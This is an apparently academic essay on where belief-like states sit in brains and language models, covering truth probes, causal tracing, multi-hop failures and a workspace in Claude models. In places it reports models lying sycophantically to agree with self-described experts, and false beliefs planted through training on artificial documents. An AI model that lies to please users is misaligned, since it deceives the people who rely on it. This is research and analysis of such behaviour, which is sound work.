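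Counting thinkers is harder if the two hemispheres share some of their states. Lockwood (1994), in *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, discusses an experiment in which a researcher flashed a mildly pornographic picture to a patient's right hemisphere. Both sides showed embarrassment, but the side that could speak couldn't say why. Perhaps each hemisphere had its own embarrassment. Or perhaps there was only one, arising deeper in the brain, which the patient experienced together with the picture and also together with her puzzlement, though she never experienced the picture and the puzzlement together. Lockwood found the second description more attractive, but he thought the evidence fitted both and wasn't sure the second made sense.

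Split-brain patients raise the same problem for the argument from missing evidence as the part of Agnes that talks does. The hemisphere that answers "dog" has no access to the word "hot", yet almost everyone would agree that the patient believes he saw "dog". So missing evidence shouldn't by itself rule out beliefs in the silent hemisphere.

The silent hemisphere is also a better candidate for having beliefs than Pears's subsystem. TJ's right hemisphere shared information with her left for nearly fifty years before her operation, so it presumably has plenty of the background knowledge that holists require. Drawing a fire after reading "hot" also requires connecting one idea to another, which a mere detector couldn't do. Dennett could say that we predict TJ's left hand best by treating her right hemisphere as knowing where the blocks go. Davidson would probably deny that this hemisphere has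 beliefs, because it can't speak and seems to understand little speech. Her left hand obeyed only 4 of 12 spoken commands, though it copied all 9 gestures the experimenter showed her.

Someone who thinks that only people have beliefs can accept all these results too. She can make an access table for the patient, with "dog" in the row for speaking and "hot" in the row for drawing with the left hand, and it will predict the same behaviour as a theory that posits two believers. Experiments can show that information reaches one channel and not another, and sometimes what is blocking it, but we can't use them to choose between these descriptions unless we have already decided what a belief is.

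We can't learn much about Agnes from any of this, since her corpus callosum is intact. We could learn more by using Ramachandran's method and offering her a choice between an expensive dinner at the restaurant on a Thursday and a cheaper one somewhere else. If she chose the cheaper dinner, we would know that whatever causes her detours can also affect her choice of prize. Mele would say that she suspects something, Pears might say that her subsystem is protecting her, and Elga and Rayo would add a row for this choice to her table.

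## Can a belief-like state be located in one part of a neural network?

Offering Agnes a choice of dinners would show whether the state behind her detours could affect another decision, but not where in her brain that state was or what she would do if we changed only that state. Researchers can investigate both questions in a large language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we can inspect every number inside such a model, change any of them, and run the model again from the same starting point. But we learn less from a model's behaviour than from a person's, because it is almost entirely text and we can't find out what a model believes by offering it a bigger prize.

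### Candidate places

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vector at a token's position, called the residual stream, and adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) work mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

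A model's belief that Paris is in France could be in a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, if that block adds information about France to the vector for "Paris". It could be in an attention head, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, if the head carries that information to the end of the sentence. Or it could be in a single neuron, one of the units inside a feed-forward block, if that neuron becomes active whenever the model processes the fact.

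The belief could also be a direction in the space of the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes for a given input. If there were only two activations, we could plot each sentence as a dot on a page. If the dots for true sentences were mostly on the right and those for false ones mostly on the left, then left to right would be a truth direction. The same idea works with 4,096 numbers, though we can't picture it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes a well-known example of a direction, which Templeton and colleagues found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active mainly for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

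A direction can involve all 4,096 numbers a little, and each number can contribute to many other directions, so a direction isn't a part in the way that a hemisphere or a layer is. A truth direction might therefore let us locate a state, but it is hardly a subsystem that could have that state.

Chalmers also distinguishes standing beliefs, which people keep even while asleep, from active judgements. He suggests that a network's standing beliefs would be in its weights (the connection strengths learned in training) and its active judgements in its activations. The weights normally stay the same from one prompt to the next, whereas the activations change with every token. Someone looking for the belief about Paris could therefore be looking for a standing belief or an active judgement, and these may be in different parts of the network.

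### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. If a probe can use layer 10's activations to classify sentences as true or false, those activations contain information about truth, but the rest of the network might never use it. Similarly, when students failed to recognise their own recorded voices, how much they sweated still indicated whose voice it was, but that information may have affected nothing else.

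Researchers test whether a network uses a state by changing it and observing the effect. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They used probes to detect from its activations whether, for example, square e4 held a black tile. When researchers changed the activations to those for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile there.

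Even a state that affects the answer may not be a belief. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that labelled one statement true and another false, then ended with the unlabelled statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time. Copying made the model more likely to answer "TRUE" at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt.

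The activations at all three places are causes of the answer. But those over the city's name probably just represent which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt already encode the word the model is about to output. Only the activations over the end of the statement, including its full stop, could plausibly represent whether the statement is true. So to locate a belief, we need to find a cause of the answer and have some reason to think it represents the statement as true.

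### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that what we decode from the state be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. We can test this on settled questions, such as whether Paris is in France, but not on contested ones, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. Herrmann and Levinstein want a model's beliefs to help explain why it performs so well, and true beliefs do that better than false ones. They concede that a model trained on misleading data could have reasonable beliefs that were mostly false, much as a part of Agnes could, but they think reasonableness is too hard to test.

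A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did well on their own collection of true and false sentences, which contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes classified sentences and their negations inconsistently.

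Coherence requires the verdicts decoded from a state to be consistent with each other. A sentence and its negation should get opposite verdicts, and rewording a sentence should not change its verdict. We can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the verdicts on the two possibilities should be opposite. But a state can be coherent without being one of the model's beliefs. If a state represented what most Westerners believe, the verdicts decoded from it for a sentence and its negation would usually be opposite, though they would fail an accuracy test that included enough popular misconceptions.

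Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across different subjects. A state that separated true from false claims about numbers, but not about cities, would not meet this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include it partly for our convenience. A model could track truth in a different way for each subject. It would in some sense have beliefs, but there would be no single representation of truth to find.

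The use criterion requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If we push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper instead, the model was probably using those activations.

A state can meet the condition of uniformity without meeting the condition of use. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found general directions in Llama models that separated truth from falsehood across many kinds of statement, and specialised directions that did so for only one kind. They nudged an 8-billion-parameter model's activations along these directions and tested it on 1,024 factual questions. Nudging along the specialised directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer, relative to a wrong one,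 by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. Nudging along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. On this test, only the specialised directions meet the condition of use, and they are not uniform.

These effects are small, and the factual quiz may not be a fair test of the general direction. Ying and colleagues derived that direction partly from cases in which a model changed its answer to agree with the user, and the quiz contains no such cases.

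### What is the state supposed to do?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) defend a view in *Are Language Models Rational?* on which a state could apparently meet all four conditions and still not be a belief. They start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are, but there is something wrong with believing it.

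Developers first train a language model to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues grant that the model's internal states may represent the world, but argue that the job of those states is to help with prediction. If a false but simpler picture of the world helped the model learn its texts better, a state belonging to that picture would be doing its job. On this argument, the states are not beliefs, because truth is not the standard for them.

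Further training can change this. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to produce answers that would get higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, the model's internal states can acquire the function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues think the same could happen if a camera connected the model to the world, or if developers deliberately chose true texts for it to learn from.

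If they are right, examining a network's layers would never be enough to show that the network contained a belief. Two networks could have the same state in the same place, with the same effects, but the state would be a belief only in the network whose training had selected it for being true.

But a similar argument could be made against human beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein answer the claim that a text predictor can't know anything by pointing out that evolution selected humans for reproducing, and we track the truth anyway. If the process that shaped a state determined its purpose, the purpose of our own beliefs might be reproduction. Hofweber and colleagues accept that they have not said precisely what makes truth the standard for a state. They also note that human raters can reward only what they take to be true.

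When they measure how strongly a model believes something, Hofweber and colleagues use only its outputs. They give the model the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it could assent, as(p), and all the ways it could dissent, ds(p). The model's degree of belief is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model assents with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2 and otherwise gives evasive replies, its degree of belief can be calculated as 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. This number describes the whole model, not any single layer. Hofweber and colleagues accept that this method would not work for a model that could lie, which is one reason to look inside the model.

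### How researchers train truth probes

Poulis and colleagues begin with 1,594 statements like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. For each statement, they record the vector h at the final full stop, where the model can have gathered information from the whole sentence, and subtract the average vector μ. The probe then calculates

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

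The vector w is the truth direction. Training adjusts w on 70% of the statements so that the probe's output is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The researchers then test the probe on the other 30%. If the vectors had only two numbers, with w = (1, 0.5) and h − μ = (2, −1), their dot product would be 1.5 and the probe would give the statement a 0.82 probability of being true.

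This method needs someone to label the statements as true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. They turned a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and the other with "No". Let p⁺ be the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" text being true, and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" text. Training makes this total as small as possible, on average:

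(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is large when the sum of the two probabilities is far from one. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that the other term stops the probe from avoiding this penalty by always answering 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.05, whereas one that gives 0.5 to both scores 0.25. The paper also describes the method as able to classify statements accurately without labels.

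But negating a sentence reverses many things other than its truth. A direction that represented what Agnes would say about Ralph would score well, since she says yes to "Ralph is faithful" and no to its negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that once the method has removed the obvious difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining difference need not be knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) suggests that the rule about negation may not matter very much, because the paired texts and standard pattern-finding produce much of the result.

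Marks and Tegmark returned to using labelled statements, which they kept deliberately simple. They averaged the activations for true and false statements separately, and took the direction from the false average to the true one. They also checked whether this direction merely tracked how likely the text was. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, truth and likelihood correlated at 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in, but at −0.63 for negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false.

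Marks and Tegmark concluded that large enough models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a direction, and that changing activations along it can make a model treat false statements as true. The direction can depend on the kind of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements that one number is larger than another separated in the opposite direction to true and false statements that one number is smaller. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

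### Do truth directions generalise?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, the answer depends heavily on where researchers look and what they test. Most of these studies report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that always ranks false statements above true ones gets 0.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that, in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also had some success on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though on several topics they worked better with "and".

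Poulis and colleagues tested every layer and found that the problem with negation varied by layer. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on other statements of that kind. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". We would expect this if they were detecting that Paris and France go together, a possibility that Marks and Tegmark had raised. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 might therefore mistake some other direction for a truth direction.

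Probes performed worse on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The information was still present in the activations, but along a different direction. Truth also became readable in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, so no single layer was best for every kind of statement.

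When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. The angle may exaggerate the difference. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer, because activations hardly vary in most dimensions. Their own measure, which gives little weight to those dimensions, accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. But Poulis and colleagues also tested transfer directly, and at some layers it dropped sharply.

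A probe that fails to transfer may have learned a quirk of its training sentences, even if the model represents truth well. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training new probes for each altered version of their sentences. They added typos, negated the sentences, rearranged them to sound like Yoda, or translated them into French and Spanish. For Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements, AUROC was at least 0.96 before the changes and fell as the wording became less like ordinary text. They found the same pattern in four model families and concluded that these models' knowledge is shallow.

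The model may instead have sometimes failed to understand the sentence, in which case there was no verdict to find. This is supported by the steeper fall in performance when Haller and colleagues used the model's own true-or-false answers instead of a probe, with a slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43 for the linear probe. So the changes seem to have harmed more than the representation of truth.

Ying and colleagues found a different kind of failure. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again as a user who claimed to be an expert and had already picked an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as sycophantic lying. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics mostly transferred well across those domains, but they detected sycophantic lying little better than chance, with an AUROC of about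 0.55.

A probe trained on every kind of statement together did well on all of them. A general truth direction may therefore exist even when probes transfer poorly, because narrower training may fail to find it. But Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a blend of specialised ones, which would explain why steering the model along it didn't help.

The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot seems to be partly responsible for the probes' failure to detect sycophantic lying. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes for other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying before that training and 0.62 after it. This poses a difficulty for Hofweber and colleagues' suggestion that such training can turn a model's states into beliefs. Raters who reward truthful answers may also reward agreeable ones, and the function of the states that produce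 agreeable answers might then be to please the user.

### Tracing a fact

A truth probe looks for a verdict on whatever statement the model is reading. Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues used in 2022, looks for a particular fact. As Chalmers describes it, they located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in a model called GPT-J as follows:

1. They ran the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and recorded its activations. It output "Paris".
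2. They ran it again but corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer output "Paris".
3. They repeated the corrupted run while restoring some of the original activations, and checked whether "Paris" came back.
4. They did the same at other places in the network to see where restoring the activations helped most.

The last token in the last layer mattered most to the model's answer, as expected, because the answer is produced there. Certain activations in a middle layer mattered next most, which suggested that the fact about the Eiffel Tower's location was stored in that layer. Researchers can edit this layer so that the model gives "Rome" as the location instead. The edited model also recommends flying to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower, so the edit does more than swap one word for another.

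Editing the model still doesn't produce anything much like a belief. Chalmers reports that when the edited model is prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't output "The Eiffel Tower". Models also handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, as if the method had found something about words rather than their meanings. The edited state does well on Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition but badly on their coherence condition.

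In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that where tracing located a fact in a model was a poor guide to where editing would work, and that editing a different layer could often change the model's answer. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, we would instead expect edits to work best there.

The fact may still have had a particular location, since an edit to a later layer could replace "Paris" with "Rome" on its way to the output. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the original fact was. Chalmers's distinction between weights and activations may also explain some of the mismatch. Tracing restores activations, which belong to one answer, whereas editing changes weights, which affect every later answer. The place where information about Paris matters most to one answer may not be the best place to change the model's future answers.

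### A log of thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to explain an AI system by its attitudes, such as belief and desire, and by what those attitudes are about. He calls this propositional interpretability. Finding concepts isn't enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding a whole proposition isn't enough either, because it matters whether the model believes that a war has started or aims to start one.

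His long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second system would record the first system's attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, the judgement, with a confidence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also describe the mechanism behind each entry, which would give some indication of where the attitude was located.

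Chalmers allows the log's entries to be "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. By that standard, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Researchers can therefore start work without deciding whether models have beliefs in the ordinary sense, but a log entry wouldn't settle that question.

Present methods could fill in only some of the lines. A probe usually tests for one proposition that researchers have chosen in advance. The method that found the Golden Gate Bridge direction can turn up concepts nobody was looking for, but it couldn't supply a separate direction for every proposition. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have begun to combine concepts. Their probes identify names and countries in a model's activations and then pair them to form propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

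Goals are even harder to detect than judgements. Suppose the model that Ying and colleagues tested answers C, then switches to A when a self-described mathematician prefers A. If the model is lying, its log should record that it judges C to be correct and has the goal of agreeing with the user. A probe trained on enough cases of this kind might detect the judgement. But Chalmers sees no obvious way to train a probe for goals unless we already have independent information about a model's goals. Without knowing the goal, it would be hard to tell whether the model still judges C to be correct or has changed its judgement because an expert disagreed.

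## How much of what a network holds can one of its parts use?

We could have a complete log of a model's thoughts and still not know which parts of the network could use each one. A judgement in layer 20 that answer C is correct might be available to every later layer or to hardly any. For a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, we can work out part of the answer from the architecture alone.

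### What one layer can read

Let x(L, t) be the residual stream at position t after layer L. Then

x(L, t) = x(L − 1, t) + F_L(x(L − 1, 1), …, x(L − 1, t))

F_L is what layer L adds, which depends on the layer's own weights and the vectors it reads. At position t, its attention heads can read only the vectors at positions up to and including t. Those vectors depend only on the text so far and on layers 1 to L − 1. So a component of layer L at position t can use only what earlier layers have written at those positions and what its own weights store.

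Even the last layer at the last position can't use everything the network holds. It can read what earlier layers computed about the text, but not facts stored in their weights that they didn't retrieve. For example, when a model is completing a sentence about Paris, its earlier layers are unlikely to retrieve the boiling point of mercury.

No component of a transformer has access to the network's total evidence, but this doesn't rule out its having beliefs, for the same reasons as in Agnes's case. What a component can access still matters because it limits the inferences that a state can take part in, and Stich used those inferences to distinguish beliefs from subdoxastic states.

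To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall that he married Yoko Ono. Suppose a model has ten layers, and only layer 3 stores the fact about the marriage and only layer 6 stores the fact about the song.

| Text the model has read | Layer 3 (stores the marriage) | Layer 6 (stores the song) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" | Adds nothing useful, because no layer has identified Lennon yet | Identifies Lennon | A wrong name |
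| The same question, then "The performer is John Lennon, and his spouse is" | Adds Yoko Ono | Has nothing to add | Yoko Ono |

In the first case, layers 7 to 10 can read that the performer is Lennon but don't store whom he married. Layer 3 stores that, but it has already run. A longer question wouldn't help, because at every later position layer 3 still reads only what layers 1 and 2 wrote. Information gets back to lower layers only if the model outputs it as a word and then reads that word. If the two facts had been in the opposite layers, the model could have answered straight away.

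Writing out the intermediate answer works rather like cross-cueing between the hemispheres of a split-brain patient. But upper layers can read what lower layers write, while the hemispheres have no direct access to each other. In this respect the upper layers are more like Pears's subsystem, which has access to the main system's evidence even though the main system has no access to the subsystem's plan.

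### Two-step questions

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for failures of this kind in six Llama and Pythia models. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata. For each model, they dropped the questions it could answer without one of the clues, for example by answering "Yoko Ono" when asked for the spouse of "Imagine". They then picked out the questions that the model got wrong even though it answered each step correctly when asked separately.

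To find out when a model had identified the performer, the researchers copied its activations at the end of the song's title into another prompt, which led the model to describe what they represented. This revealed the performer in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. When the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the performer first became readable around layer 8 on average, and the spouse around layer 17. In four of the six models, the performer appeared later when the model failed. In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, the average rose from about layer 9 to layer 12. In the other two models, the performer appeared slightly earlier when the model failed, so lateness can't fully explain the failures.

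The researchers also reran the failed questions, this time copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one so that the earlier layers could process the later result. This produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and the position they copied. They counted a failure as repaired if copying between any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs, so an ordinary second pass might repair far fewer. But since the weights hadn't changed, the repairs suggest that many of the failures were failures of access.

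Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had learned. The model learned every fact individually, but saw only some of them combined in two-step questions. It could eventually answer new two-step questions if it had seen the second fact in other two-step questions. If it had seen the second fact only individually, its accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained it.

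Their explanation closely matches the invented example. When the model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers turn the result into an output. The upper layers therefore don't learn to look up the fact, although a two-step question requires them to. Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four and ran the input through them twice. With the same weights available for both steps, the model could combine facts of every kind.

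Other failures can't be due to where a network stores its facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contained all the facts. It gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked a question that required following one of these links. Guessing would score 33.3%. Of the newly trained models in the study, only transformers with 8 billion parameters did better. They scored about 50% after training on a trillion tokens, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

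Models may be able to get the benefit of written steps with less computation. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that models trained with its method did about as well on two-step questions as models that wrote out their reasoning. When the training data included the necessary facts, the models trained with its method were over 20% more accurate than models using other methods without written reasoning.

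Suppose a model can say whom Lennon married but can't answer the question about "Imagine". We have little reason to say that layer 3 believes Lennon married Ono while the rest of the model doesn't. As far as we know, layer 3 only uses the fact to add one name when another comes up. The whole model can state the fact, and can use it in further reasoning once it has written down Lennon's name. David Lewis failed to put together his beliefs about Princeton, and we still credited him with each of them. If the model has beliefs at all, these failures fit best with the whole model having a belief that it can use for some questions and not others.

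### Facts that work in one direction

A language model can sometimes use a fact to answer one question but not the reverse question. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. They reported that GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but reversed questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" 33% of the time.

The restriction to earlier positions helps to explain why a model can fail to reverse a fact it has learned. A model learns by predicting each word from the words before it, so the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains it to produce her name after his, but not his after hers. When the sentence is in the prompt, later positions have access to both names, and Berglund and colleagues found that models could then reverse the fact. A model that writes out its reasoning might therefore find her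 son's name by listing actors and naming their mothers, provided that the list includes Tom Cruise.

Believing that Pfeiffer was Cruise's mother is nearly the same as believing that Cruise was her son, so it would be odd to conclude that GPT-4 believed the first but not the second. It is simpler to say that GPT-4 had patchy access to one piece of information, as Lucille did when she could recognise the name Gretl but not produce it.

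### Answers that a model recognises but doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs reveal. They asked three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if the model hadn't produced it. They then scored every answer in several ways and measured how well each way of scoring separated right answers from wrong ones:

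K = (number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (number of pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

External scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it was to generate an answer or to label the answer true when prompted. The internal score came from a probe on the model's activations after the model processed the question and a proposed answer.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58. The researchers illustrate the scoring for Gemma 2 9B with two right answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of generating each answer was higher for the right answer in three pairs. Its probability of calling each answer true was higher for the right answer in five pairs, and the probe scored the right answer higher in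 all eight.

Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The probe reads activations that arise only after someone has supplied an answer. The network seems able to recognise "Volvo Buses" as a better answer than "BMW", but that doesn't mean it contained "Volvo Buses" before the answer was supplied. The probe also gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 of being correct, which was higher than for the alternatives but too low to be a firm judgement.

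Asking the model whether an answer was true always worked better than looking at how likely the model was to generate it. This is Lucille's situation again, and it is some evidence that the whole model has a belief, because the information affects what the model says. Where only the probe can find the information, we have no evidence that the model uses it for anything. Gekhman and colleagues also accept that their definition ignores related facts, such as whether a model that knows the capital of France knows that Paris is in France. A holist would want to know about those before calling the state a belief. For now, what only the probe can find is best described as stored information.

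### How deep does an implanted belief go?

The edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome spread to only some of the implications. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared how far a false belief spread when they asserted it in the prompt, edited particular weights, or trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents that took it for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Most of their tests used Llama 3.3 70B.

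One falsehood was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked each model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, all of which hotter ovens should affect. The models that had read the claim in the prompt or learned it from documents generally applied it in these tasks. The edited models did poorly, often getting one consequence right without fitting it together with the others. The comparison may be a little unfair to editing, because the method works on single sentences, so the researchers had to break a detailed story into separate claims to use it.

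The prompted models often abandoned their claims when told to answer from first principles, or when another model argued against them for four turns. The models trained on documents mostly kept theirs, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a method that combines the two approaches by training a model on documents that match claims in its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still abandoned the claims when someone disputed them over several turns.

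So wide access is not enough for belief. Every layer can read a claim in the prompt at all later positions, whereas layers below the one storing a fact can't use that fact until the model has written it down. Yet the claim in the prompt behaved less like a belief than the stored fact did. The prompted model arguably responded correctly, since everything it had learned about baking was evidence against the claim.

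Slocum and colleagues count resistance to argument as a sign of belief, while Helton says that a state must be open to revision to be a belief at all. The two claims are compatible up to a point. You wouldn't give up your view about cakes after four turns of argument either, but that doesn't show that nothing could change your mind. But if no evidence could move the trained model from 450°F, its state would be like the brain-injured woman's view about the farmers' market.

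Some of the trained models also contradicted themselves. One had learned from documents that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. It used the false law to solve physics problems and to estimate the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers gave it a text that stated this law and asked what was wrong with the text, it correctly identified the law as false. We could record this in an access table, with one row for solving problems and another for checking texts, without supposing that one part of the network believed the inverse cube law and another didn't.

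Ordinary truth probes of the model's internal activations mostly classified falsehoods as true, whether they had been prompted or trained into the model, except for the most absurd ones. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller Llama model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents, such as a false report of a recent event. The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probes detected, because they may be responding to something odd about artificial documents.

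The plausible falsehoods that models learned from documents affect the models' code, estimates and arguments. This is good evidence that each model as a whole believes them, and it doesn't depend on finding the falsehoods in any particular layer.

### Information that many parts can use

Some of a network's states are available to far more of its parts than others are. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report such states in Anthropic's Claude models. They compare them to the contents of a global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work largely in isolation, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can access.

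To find these states, the researchers looked for directions that dispose a model to say particular words. For each layer L, they calculated

J_L = average of ∂x(final, t′) / ∂x(L, t), for all t′ ≥ t

J_L measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer L and position t affects the final layer, at that position and later ones. It is an average over a thousand texts, so that it reflects what the model is generally disposed to say rather than what it happened to say in one text. Combining J_L with the step that turns final-layer vectors into words gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The direction for "spider", for instance, makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later.

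The model can use such a direction without outputting the word it stands for. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction became active in the middle layers, and the model answered "8". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in those layers, it answered "6". On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the new middle step 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

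One representation could also serve several purposes. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. This worked less reliably for other subjects. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

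The network's structure also seems suited to spreading this information. Within the workspace layers, the next feed-forward block amplified these directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small set of attention heads copied them from one position to another. When the researchers artificially activated a concept while the model read the user's message, the model could name it 54% of the time. Switching off the top 1% of these heads reduced this to 9%, whereas switching off random heads didn't reduce it.

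In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions. They helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, so the work had some expert scrutiny from outside the company, though it is still Anthropic's study of its own models.

Even a workspace doesn't give any part of the network access to everything. In Sonnet 4.5 the workspace begins about 38% of the way through the layers, so earlier layers can't read its contents unless the model writes them out. It typically holds about 25 active directions at a time, which account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. It also seems to hold a collection of words rather than sentences. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, we can't tell whether the model represents the claim that spiders have eight legs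 or the question of whether they do. So finding a word in the workspace doesn't by itself show that the model believes anything.

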